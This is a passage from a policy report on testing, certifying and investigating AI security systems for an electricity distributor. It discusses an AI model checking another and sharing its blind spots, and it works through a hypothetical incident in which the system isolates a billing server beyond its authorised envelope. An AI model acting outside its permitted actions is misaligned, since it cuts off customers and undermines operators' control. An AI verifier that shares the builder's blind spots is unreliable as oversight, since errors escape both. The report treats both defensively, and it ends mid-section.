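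Published tests also contain far fewer distinct situations than trials. The 794 cases in *SIR-Bench* come from 129 incident patterns. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, two kinds of scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Testers should report the number of distinct situations as well as the number of trials.

An adversary violates the assumption more seriously, because they choose the situation. Ghanem points out that an opponent looks for a mistake the defence makes and then reuses it. A system that errs once in 1,000 ordinary cases might err every time an intruder repeats one trick. More ordinary trials won't reduce that risk, so the distributor should never average red-team results into its false-action rate.

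### When one AI checks another

Analysts would need 300 hours to judge 3,000 proposals at six minutes each, so a vendor might offer a second AI model to judge them instead. Ghanem warns that this model may share the blind spots of the one it checks, especially if the two have similar training data or were developed from the same earlier model. Hiring a different company doesn't solve the problem if it uses the same model.

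Ghanem's mathematics, adapted from older work on software reliability, involves a builder that makes mistakes and a verifier that looks for them. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the builder makes a mistake in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the verifier misses it. If nothing beyond the situation links the two, the share of cases in which a mistake escapes both is the average of the product:

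$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b(X)\,t(X)] = E[b(X)]\,E[t(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}(b(X),t(X))$$

Multiplying the two average error rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. The covariance is positive when the situations that defeat the builder also tend to defeat the verifier. The coincident-failure ratio compares actual escapes with the number that independence would predict:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{esc}}}{P_{\text{emit}}\,P_{\text{miss}}}$$

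$P_{\text{emit}}$ is the builder's error rate. $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the verifier's miss rate on flaws that testers planted independently of the builder. Since $P_{\text{esc}}$ equals $P_{\text{emit}}$ times the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws, $P_{\text{emit}}$ cancels:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the builder's flaws}}{\text{miss rate on independently planted flaws}}$$

Suppose the distributor's triage model misjudges 100 of 1,000 cases, and a second model misses 10% of planted errors. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would miss ten of the first one's mistakes. If it misses 30 instead, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 3, and the covariance is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the second model is better at catching the first one's mistakes than at catching planted errors.

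Estimating the ratio reliably takes a fair number of flaws. With 100 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 3 runs from about 1.5 to 5.8. With 20 of each, the interval includes 1. The planted flaws must also be as hard to spot as the builder's own, because easier ones would raise the ratio by themselves. Comparing several verifiers on the same flaws helps distinguish a shared blind spot from a hard problem.

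Ghanem states which parts of the argument rest on measurements. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and found substantial overlap in the inputs on which the versions failed. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from 12 different models failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that a majority vote among five captured less than half of the expected gain. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

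Ghanem's central claim about building, defending and testing remains a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured the effect across all three together. The claim that the vendor's name is a poor guide to independence is also still a hypothesis. Ghanem also predicts that human reviewers will share more of a machine's errors if they see its verdict before doing their own review. Bono's trial suggests the same, but it did not compare this order with the reverse.

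The alert-triage replay offers some evidence from defensive work. All five of its approaches missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas their individual miss rates imply about nine shared misses if they had failed independently. The five used the same model, so the overlap fits Ghanem's argument, but 20 of the 26 alerts came from one kind of website scan that may just be hard to recognise.

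The same study suggests that checking can still help when the checker uses the same model. When an agent reviewed its own reasoning, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers then built a version with three agents, all using the same model. One proposed a verdict, another challenged it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decided. The third agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and changed no right ones to wrong, and the share of attack alerts missed fell to 3.1%. The researchers designed this version after studying failures on the same alerts, so it could perform worse on new ones.

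The distributor should let a second model mark the routine cases, have people mark a random sample of them, and calculate the ratio from flaws that the red team planted. People should mark every case involving a server.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of security AI working without human help took place in August 2025. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had seven finalist systems try to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

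DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43. It gives the patch rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", and Ghanem repeats this, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA's editor's note, which corrected the total from 70 to 63, also suggests that the rate is based on all planted flaws. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the semifinal patch rate on the same basis, as 15 of 59. An early report by Cybersecurity Dive put the final's rate at 61% because it divided by the uncorrected total of 70.

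Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, so a buyer of one system should expect fewer. Zhang and colleagues also found that an ordinary fuzzer, a basic tool that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the planted flaws, or about half.

Reliability affected the teams' rankings more than ingenuity did. The systems that finished second and third showed no activity after the third and fourth of the seven phases, respectively. The winner kept working throughout and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that dependably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Three unscored practice rounds had also exposed problems that would have caused failures in the final. The distributor should therefore let its system run for at least a week without the vendor's engineers stepping in.

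Automatic checks also passed many faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents separately and had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The review took two person-weeks, and reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

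Patching code differs from defending a network. During the final, no intruder adapted to the systems, and bad patches didn't lock anyone out. The challenge is good evidence that AI can do long technical work unaided, but the distributor can't use it to estimate how often such a system would isolate the wrong machine.

### Benchmarks of defensive AI

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds fewer benchmarks for defence than for attack, and notes that developers can tune a system to a fixed test. A good score on an attack benchmark is a poor substitute for a test of defence. In December, *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the best model at attack in Cisco's Sec-ACE benchmark was not the best at investigating and repairing the damage.

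Some defensive benchmarks test little more than the ability to answer exam questions. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises a Meta benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions, because analysts also have to handle several alerts at once, ask follow-up questions and decide when to escalate.

Models do worse on more open-ended tasks. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) had models hunt for attackers in recorded data. The best model found 46% on average, and none reached the 50% pass mark, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Simbian, the security vendor behind the benchmark, set the pass mark itself.

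Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, gave 23 models disk copies of ten hacked cloud servers, along with the alerts from each, and asked for an investigation and a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%. No model found every problem and planned its repair on any of the servers. The models were better at finding the intrusion itself (75.4% on average) than hidden ways for the intruder to return (58.8%). An analyst who relied on such a report to put a computer back into service might let the intruder back in. Three other language models marked the reports, which raises Ghanem's question about shared blind spots.

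Scoring rules also reflect a judgement about harm. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) deducts 20 points for a wrong containment action and 20 for a missing one. Barnes penalises wrong actions but not missed containment. Neither rule suits the distributor, because wrongly isolating the control-room server is far worse than leaving an infected office computer connected for an hour. The distributor should therefore weight the results by its own estimates of harm.

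None of these benchmarks lets an AI system disconnect machines that people are using, or runs for weeks with attacks as rare as they are in an ordinary company. *SIR-Bench* leaves deliberate attacks on the agent to future work, and *SecRespond* tests plans without carrying them out. The distributor can use published scores to eliminate weak products, but it has to measure false actions in its own shadow trial. It should also keep its test cases secret from the vendor and replace them regularly, because the vendor could otherwise train its system on them.

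## Obtaining a certificate and keeping it valid after updates

A shadow trial shows the distributor how the system behaves on its own network, but the distributor has to choose a product first. At that stage vendors mostly offer certificates, and the distributor needs to know what each one covers.

### Four things a certificate can attest

A certificate could attest that an AI security system is hard for an intruder to take over, that it makes good decisions, that its vendor is well run, or that its user operates it properly. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a well-run vendor might sell a product that no intruder has ever broken into but that wrongly isolates the billing server during every data migration.

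| Scheme | Product is secure | Decisions are good | Maker is well managed | User operates it properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act assessment | Yes | Barely | Partly (how it handles vulnerabilities) | No |
| Common Criteria and its EU version | Yes, for the functions the vendor lists | No | Partly | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Yes | Partly, if the user holds the certificate |
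| US audits of AI developers | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act assessment, for high-risk systems only | Yes | Yes, but the provider usually assesses itself | Yes | No |

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The EU's version, EUCC, has been in use since February 2025. The vendor lists the security functions it claims and the threats it assumes, and a laboratory checks the product against that list. The laboratory can confirm that an intrusion detection product raises alarms as its specification describes, but it doesn't have to measure how often the alarms are right.

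ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can certify a vendor against it without running the vendor's product. The distributor could also seek the certificate for its own use of AI, which would be some evidence that it operates the system properly.

The American audits cover companies that build the most capable general models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A security vendor may build its product on one of these models, but an audit of the model's developer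 reveals very little about how the product chooses between sending an alert and isolating a system.

An independent check on the quality of the system's decisions is therefore missing. Testing laboratories such as AV-TEST come closest to providing one, since they certify antivirus products partly on how rarely the products raise false alarms. But they test with files and websites, not by letting a product disconnect machines on a company's live network.

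Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act might partly fill the gap, because it requires manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks. Legislators were probably thinking of hijacked devices that flood websites with traffic, but the wording also covers wrongly isolating a server. If assessors adopted that reading, they would have to ask vendors for false-action rates, but the distributor should not assume that they will adopt it.

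Evidence that people can control the system may also be weaker than it appears. Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for verifying human oversight under the AI Act and classify them all as controls rather than tests. An assessor who used only those methods would confirm that an override exists, but would not time an analyst using it while 60 proposals arrive.

### Who examines the product

Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of critical-infrastructure systems assess those systems themselves, without a notified body. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU law. Among the uses listed in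 Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body, although the European Commission can extend outside assessment to the others. So even if the version that can block grid commands is high-risk, its provider decides whether it is accurate enough.

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is stricter about who may examine a security product. It offers four procedures:

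- **Internal control (module A).** The maker assesses its own product.
- **Type examination (modules B and C).** A notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the maker then ensures that every copy matches.
- **Full quality assurance (module H).** A notified body approves and monitors the quality system under which the maker designs and produces its products.
- **European certification.** The maker obtains a certificate under a scheme, such as EUCC, that the European Commission has designated for the purpose.

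Makers of class II products may not assess their own products through internal control. Makers of class I products may do so only if they fully apply recognised standards or a certification scheme. If none exists yet, they need a notified body too. In both classes, a European certificate counts only if it reaches at least the "substantial" level of assurance. As an exception, makers of open-source products in either class may use internal control if they publish the technical documentation.

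A product's class depends on its core function, so it is a poor guide to how much damage the product could do. Under the official definitions in Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a product that mainly watches network traffic for intruders is an intrusion detection system and is in class II, even though it cannot change anything on the network. Antivirus software, which can quarantine files by itself, is in class I. The two versions of the distributor's system that isolate or block things probably count as intrusion prevention, which would also put them in class II.

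A buyer cannot always tell from the CE mark whether a third party examined the product. The notified body's number follows the mark only under full quality assurance, so a product that passed a type examination carries the same mark, without a number, as one assessed only by its manufacturer. The distributor should ask for the full declaration of conformity and the supporting certificate.

### When both laws apply

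If an AI security system is high-risk and also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's procedure normally governs both assessments. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 78* reproduces the exception. If the AI Act would let the provider assess itself, but the system is also an important or critical product, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. (Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act limits this, for important products, to those that need outside assessment.)

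For the version that blocks grid commands, a notified body would therefore examine whether an intruder could take over the system. The provider alone would examine whether the system blocks the right commands, keeps adequate logs and allows human oversight. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements does not show that the system does these things, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* keeps the AI Act's rules on accuracy and robustness in force.

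The line between security and good decisions is less clear than this division of labour suggests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the AI Act as separating failures by cause. Robustness concerns accidental errors and faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attempts by outsiders to change what the system does. On that reading, a system that locks out staff because of clock drift has a robustness problem, which the provider assesses. If an intruder provokes the same lockout, it is arguably a cybersecurity problem, which a notified body should assess. A missing cap on suspensions could allow both kinds of lockout.

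The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act say that the risk assessment of a high-risk system should cover attempts to alter its behaviour, including by data poisoning. The distributor should therefore ask whether the notified body tried to provoke the system into false actions or only tried to break into it.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the AI Act accepts certain European cybersecurity certificates as evidence of cybersecurity, but the law behind those certificates counts accidents as well as attacks as cyber threats. It is therefore unclear how much such a certificate establishes about robustness.

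### Standards and assessors in December 2026

The product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late enough to affect who needs an outside assessor. The first, which sets out general principles for all products, appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are still to come. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that drafts for firewalls, SIEM systems and antivirus software went out for comment in August, with final versions expected by December. A finished standard gives makers a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

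Until then, a vendor of a class I product has no harmonised standard to apply in full and may have to queue for a notified body alongside the class II vendors. EU states are supposed to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the law's main duties begin. A newly designated body can start work two weeks after its state notifies the Commission if it is accredited and nobody objects, or after two months if it is not accredited. A distributor that signs a contract in 2027 should ask which notified body the vendor has engaged and when the examination will take place.

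The AI Act's standards are also unfinished, and its duties for critical-infrastructure systems begin at almost the same time, in December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on cybersecurity, risk management and logging that were out for consultation in July. It had no separate entry on accuracy or robustness, the qualities that buyers of AI security systems find hardest to check themselves.

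### Seven conditions as a draft certificate

Kang and colleagues propose seven conditions for judging whether an organisation took due care with an automated defence system. These conditions are the most specific draft available of what a certificate for such systems could require. However, Kang and colleagues did not write them as a product standard and do not claim that meeting them gives legal immunity.

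| Condition | How well an assessor can measure it | The distributor |
|---|---|---|
| A versioned action envelope and a list of forbidden actions | Easy to confirm that it exists; harder to judge whether it is sensible | Meets it with version 12 |
| Authorisation beforehand and timely human review of high-impact actions | Well, if drills include bursts of proposals | Meets it only if few actions wait for approval at once |
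| Independent red-team and shadow-trial evidence from within the envelope | Poorly, because there is no pass mark | Has useful evidence on office computers but hardly any on the billing server |
| Tamper-evident logs | Well, if a second source supplies the number of actions | Meets it if every action on a server has a complete record |
| Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline | Very well, from dates | Meets it easily, but may install a bad update quickly |
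| Several override channels, with rehearsals on a published schedule | Well, from times and pass rates | Meets it if it passes the halt and recovery drills |
| Incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | Lateness is easy to see; incidents that nobody reported are not | Can build on its reports under the NIS2 Directive |

Only systems that take high-impact actions would need all seven. Systems that take reversible actions would need a risk assessment, logging, rollback, an override and controls on updates, and advisory systems would need none. The boundary between the top two tiers would have to be clearer before an assessor could use it. Kang and colleagues put business-critical actions in the top tier, but in their example, isolating a server that customers depend on belongs to the middle tier. So the distributor could not tell which tier its emergency power over the billing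 server falls into.

A bigger weakness is that none of the seven conditions limits how often the system may be wrong. The third requires an independent evaluation but not a good result. A system could later lose its authority for repeated false actions, but it could still qualify while taking 15 a day if its operator had declared the envelope, kept the logs and rehearsed the rollback. The draft mainly describes careful operation, so it does little to fill the empty cell.

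A certificate for AI security systems would need an eighth condition, a measured limit on wrong decisions for each type of action. An entry might read, "Isolates office computers; false actions below 2%, with 95% confidence, from 150 distinct situations without an error." The entry should also give the proportion of genuine attacks in the test, the share of staged attacks the system contained, and the version the assessor tested. The certificate should exclude any action for which the assessor has too little evidence.

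The certificate would also need two parts, because a vendor cannot attest that the distributor's analysts answer the phone at night. The vendor would hold the part covering the product's security, logging and decisions, and the distributor would hold the part covering its envelope, drills and incident reports. The distributor would renew its part when its network or staffing changed. This division would also make it easier to assess rare actions. One distributor might see three proposals about its billing server in a 25-day trial, but a vendor that pooled trials from 100 similar customers would have 300. If none was wrong and the cases were independent, the false-action rate would be below 1%, though each customer would still have to check that its own server was not unusual.

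The thresholds should be the same for everyone at each level. Kang and colleagues let operators adjust theirs, which makes sense inside one company. In a public scheme, adjustable thresholds would let two products carry the same certificate after passing very different tests.

### When an update makes a new product

A certificate describes a product as it was when it was assessed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must check compliance again after a "substantial modification" and, where applicable, obtain a new assessment. A substantial modification is a change after sale that affects compliance with the law's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. If a notified body took part in the original assessment, the manufacturer should tell it about any change that might qualify as substantial.

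The European Union gives some guidance in the law's recitals on which updates are substantial. A security update is not substantial if it only lowers the risk of attack and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. A new feature often is substantial, even if it ships with a security update, because it gives attackers more to target. A change of purpose is substantial if the maker did not foresee it in its original risk assessment. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced further, non-binding guidance on this and other topics, with 67 practical examples in all.

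A new signature for known malware should not require the distributor's system to be reassessed, but adding the ability to block commands to substations almost certainly should. A retrained model with the same list of permitted actions is a harder case. It might be no easier to break into than its predecessor but isolate twice as many healthy computers. Unless assessors read the availability requirement broadly, the product's certificate would remain valid despite a change that matters greatly to the distributor.

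The AI Act covers this better, but only for high-risk systems. It defines substantial modifications to include unplanned changes that affect compliance with any of the Act's requirements, including accuracy. The provider first decides whether a change qualifies, and an authority may later question that decision.

Customers can trigger these rules too. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the Commission's earlier draft guidance, explains that whoever makes or commissions a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer under the Act. If the distributor paid a consultant to connect an office-security product to its substations, it could take on a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and a provider's duties under the AI Act.

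Refusing updates is an unsafe way to keep a certificate valid. After a substantial modification, a maker may provide security fixes only for its newest version, as long as customers can move to that version without paying for it or for new equipment. A distributor that stayed on the version the assessor examined could therefore have a known, unpatched vulnerability even though its certificate was still valid.

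A notified body that finds a product no longer complies must require corrections, and suspend or withdraw the certificate if necessary. It reports this to the authority that supervises it and shares relevant information with other notified bodies. The articles on these duties do not require the notified body to tell customers, so the distributor's contract should require the vendor to tell them within a day.

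### How a content update escaped the checks

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon security software, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart until somebody repaired them by hand. Affected organisations included airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike explained the cause the following month in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

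Falcon's sensor is a program that runs deep inside Windows, and CrowdStrike releases new versions of it only after extensive testing. The sensor also interprets data in content files, which specify the behaviour to look for and which CrowdStrike could send out several times a day.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition for this new detection type had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first, because the tests and the first content files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

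The July update was the first to put a real criterion in the 21st field. An automated validator passed the file because the validator, like the definition, was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already gone to customers everywhere at once.

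Each check did roughly what its designers intended. Testers had examined the sensor, the validator had examined the content, and four earlier files of the same type had worked in the field. But nobody had run the new content through the actual sensor before release. Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers could not make up for the missing test, because it covered sensor releases and not each later content file.

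In response to these findings, CrowdStrike made the sensor check the length of the list, corrected the validator, began testing content in the real interpreter and introduced staged releases. It also gave customers more control over when they receive new content.

An AI security system contains far more "content" of this kind. Its model instructions, alert thresholds, lists of trusted suppliers and feeds of known bad addresses can all change what it does without changing the software an assessor examined. A validator can count the fields in an update like CrowdStrike's, but it has no equivalent check for a new paragraph in a language model's instructions, which might alter the model's decisions on cases the paragraph never mentions. A certificate should therefore list everything that can change a decision, whatever the vendor calls it, and require the vendor to test new content together with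 the model that will use it.

### Ways of handling updates

The strictest approach is to recertify every new version, which might be reasonable for a product that changes twice a year. But showing that no more than one action in 1,000 is false takes about 25 days of the distributor's traffic, and a vendor that retrains its model weekly would release three newer versions before the trial ended. Customers would either run uncertified software or wait while attackers used methods that the old version did not recognise.

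The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed a similar problem with medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

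A security vendor's plan might allow monthly retraining with the same permitted actions, provided that each new model passed tests on old incidents and a short shadow trial. A new type of action would fall outside the plan. The AI Act treats systems that keep learning after sale in a similar way, and changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. But the FDA reviews a device maker's plan, while a provider that assesses itself would approve its own. Attackers also change their methods, so a fixed set of test cases would go out of date faster than a set of X-rays, and the plan would have to specify who adds new attacks.

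Staged release sends an update to a few computers before the rest. It would probably have limited the CrowdStrike outage to a small share of customers, because a computer that crashes on startup is easy to notice. It is much worse at detecting poor decisions. If the distributor puts a new model on 60 of its 6,000 computers, that group will produce about 1.2 of the 120 daily actions. If one action in 100 is mistaken, the first mistake would appear after 83 days on average.

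Running the new model in shadow beside the old one, on the whole network, is much faster. The distributor would collect 300 proposals in two and a half days, which at the same error rate would give a 95% chance of at least one false action. The analysts can also save time by judging only the cases on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 3% of 3,000 cases, judging those 90 cases would take nine hours, compared with 300 hours for all of them. The comparison shows whether the update made things worse, but it will not reveal mistakes that both models make.

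Continuous monitoring measures false actions after the update goes live. No other method covers situations that nobody thought to test, but it can raise an alarm only after real mistakes have happened. It is best used as the condition for keeping a certificate. If the false-action rate for one type of action exceeds the certified limit, the certificate lapses for that action and the system goes back to asking for approval. Kang and colleagues similarly suspend only the playbook that failed.

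The distributor needs a combination, which it could write into the contract like this:

| Change | Before release | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New signature or bad address | Test in the real software, then release in stages | Stays valid |
| New instructions, threshold or retrained model within an approved plan | Replay old incidents, then compare with the old model in shadow | Stays valid if both tests pass |
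| Different underlying model | Full shadow trial and red-team exercise | An assessor reviews the part on decisions |
| New type of action or new class of target | Full assessment | Does not cover the new power until the assessor has finished |
| Urgent update during an attack | Test that it runs, then release in advisory mode | Covers automatic action once the normal tests pass |

The last row is a compromise. An urgent update that can only raise alerts might still crash a computer, but it cannot lock out the staff. Analysts can use the new detection at once, though the response to the attack the vendor wrote it for will be slower than an automatic one.

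### Whether certification reduces harm

Nobody has measured whether certifying AI security systems prevents damage, because no such certificate exists. The evidence from other certification schemes is mixed, and much of it is flawed because organisations choose whether to seek a certificate.

Cyber Essentials is a British scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies organisations with five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The UK government reports that certified organisations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference is probably due to the protections. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined 200 vulnerabilities and concluded that the five protections would wholly or partly mitigate nearly all of them. But the study looked at attacks using widely available tools, which are the kind the scheme is meant to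 stop.

Careful organisations are also more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that 1% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates will be 1.4% for certified organisations and 3.8% for the rest. Certified organisations would then make 63% fewer claims simply because more of them are careful. Self-selection on that scale would not explain the whole 92% difference, but the true effect of certification could be much smaller than that figure.

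Certification can also attract less trustworthy vendors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. This was because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and the requirements were too lax to keep them out. A vendor whose product often isolates the wrong machines has a similar reason to advertise a certificate for good management.

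Strict schemes can also miss serious flaws. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found a weakness in how Infineon chips generated encryption keys, which let an attacker work out some of the secret keys from the public ones. The chips had passed demanding evaluations, including under Common Criteria, and chips with the flaw had been in use since at least 2012. Estonia had to replace the certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. This single case doesn't show how often certified products fail, since researchers don't publish papers about certified chips that work, but it shows that a high grade doesn't guarantee security even for a narrow technical function.

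The best evidence is about auditors and comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a different arrangement, in which the researchers chose the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

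Because the researchers assigned factories at random, self-selection cannot explain the result. The result may not carry over fully to software, since smoke is easier to measure than the quality of a containment decision. The same problem could still arise under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the maker chooses its notified body and normally pays the fees. The law forbids tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments, but a notified body that fails too many products could still lose customers to a more lenient one. In a certification scheme for AI security systems, the scheme's owner should therefore assign the assessor, and a second laboratory should repeat a random sample of the tests.

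## Investigating an incident and assigning responsibility

A system that has passed its tests will still sometimes isolate the wrong machine, and the distributor then has to find out why and who is responsible. Suppose that one Saturday evening the billing team starts an approved data migration that renames hundreds of thousands of files on the billing server. The AI security system mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. Customers cannot pay their bills, and those with prepayment meters cannot buy electricity.

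The example applies Kang and colleagues' migration case to the distributor. The investigator should not be anyone who approved the action envelope, worked the shift or sold the software.

### Preserving the records

Before doing anything else, the investigator suspends all scheduled deletion, copies the audit trail and checks its latest fingerprint against the one an outside witness holds. Some of the most useful evidence lies outside the trail and disappears quickly:

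- the system's own copy of the change calendar, which the next update will overwrite;
- the model and its instructions, which the vendor may replace within days;
- what the analysts' screens displayed, and how many other cases were open;
- the billing server's memory, which a restart erases.

Restoring service to customers comes first, so staff may have to restart the server before anyone can copy its memory. If they do, they should record the restart.

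Nobody knows yet that the alarm was false, and an intruder could have used the migration as cover. The investigator therefore checks that the renamed files open normally, that their new names match the migration plan, and that only the migration's account changed them. All three checks succeed.

### Rebuilding the timeline

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 15:30 | The security system receives its last copy of the change calendar | Calendar link's log |
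| Friday 16:10 | A manager approves the migration and enters it in the calendar | Calendar |
| Saturday 21:00 | The migration starts | Billing server |
| 21:07 | The system diagnoses ransomware and starts a one-minute countdown | Audit trail |
| 21:08 | The system isolates the server | Audit trail and network switch |
| 21:11 | The billing team telephones the security operations centre | Phone records |
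| 21:16 | An analyst reverses the isolation | Audit trail |
| 21:39 | Customers can pay again | Payment service |

These times are corrected for differences between clocks. The billing server's clock was two minutes slow, so its log recorded the loss of connection at 21:06, before the system had proposed anything. An investigator who trusted that log might have blamed a network fault.

### Checking the envelope

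The system isolated the billing server without approval, so the investigator checks whether version 12's emergency exception applied. The exception requires two independent signs of ransomware and no approved work in the change calendar.

The system's copy of the calendar was almost 30 hours old and showed no approved work, so the calendar condition was met according to that copy but not in fact. The investigator should record both findings, because whoever maintained the link is at fault if the software acted on an outdated calendar, while the vendor is at fault if the software ignored an accurate one.

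The other condition was not met, however it is interpreted. The system counted mass renaming and heavy disk activity as two independent signs, but they are not independent, so the isolation was outside the envelope. If the isolation had been inside the envelope and still wrong, the investigator would have had to ask why the executive approved that envelope.

### Whether a person could have intervened

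In practice, nobody had a fair chance to prevent the isolation. The analyst on shift worked for the managed security firm, and nobody had told the firm about the migration. A proper review takes six minutes, but the countdown lasted only one minute. The billing team would have recognised the migration immediately, but the distributor had never arranged for them to see the countdown.

The analyst reversed the action nine minutes after the system proposed it, within the distributor's ten-minute limit. Recovery took another 23 minutes, within the 30-minute limit.

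### Which party could have prevented the error

Kang and colleagues organise this part of an investigation with a matrix that records four things about each party $x$:

$$RADE(x) = \langle r_x, A_x, D_x, E_x \rangle$$

The table lists each party's role, its authority (what it could do), its duty (what it should have done) and the evidence of what it did. The paper's example puts the deploying organisation and its security supervisor in one row, which is risky because the organisation's failures could then look like the supervisor's. The version below separates them and adds a column for findings.

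| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor's accountable executive | Approve or narrow the envelope | Ensure that the envelope has current information | Envelope versions; calendar link's log | Set no maximum age for the calendar |
| Analyst on shift | Postpone or reverse actions; halt the system | Watch actions and reverse mistakes | Screen records; response times; workload | Could not realistically prevent the isolation; reversed it in time |
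| Managed security firm | Escalate cases to the distributor | Monitor within agreed times; preserve records | Escalation log; contract | Met its duties |
| AI vendor | Change the model and rules; withdraw playbooks | Test the product and disclose its limits | Software versions; test reports | Counted two effects of one cause as independent signs |
| Cloud provider | Release its records | Deliver usable records promptly | Delivery log | Delivered them two days late, which delayed the investigation but did not cause the isolation |

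Investigators still have to check whether correcting either fault would have changed the outcome. An engineer first adds the migration to the calendar and replays the alert, and the system asks for approval. The engineer then restores the outdated calendar, makes the software count the renaming and disk activity as one sign, and replays the alert. The system again asks for approval. Either the distributor or the vendor could therefore have prevented the isolation on its own, so neither is excused by the other's mistake.

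Kang and colleagues also divide responsibility in their version, faulting the deployer for not passing on information about planned changes, the supplier for how its product handled changing data, and the infrastructure provider for how it delivered logs.

### The apportionment score

They then combine three findings about the deployer into a score:

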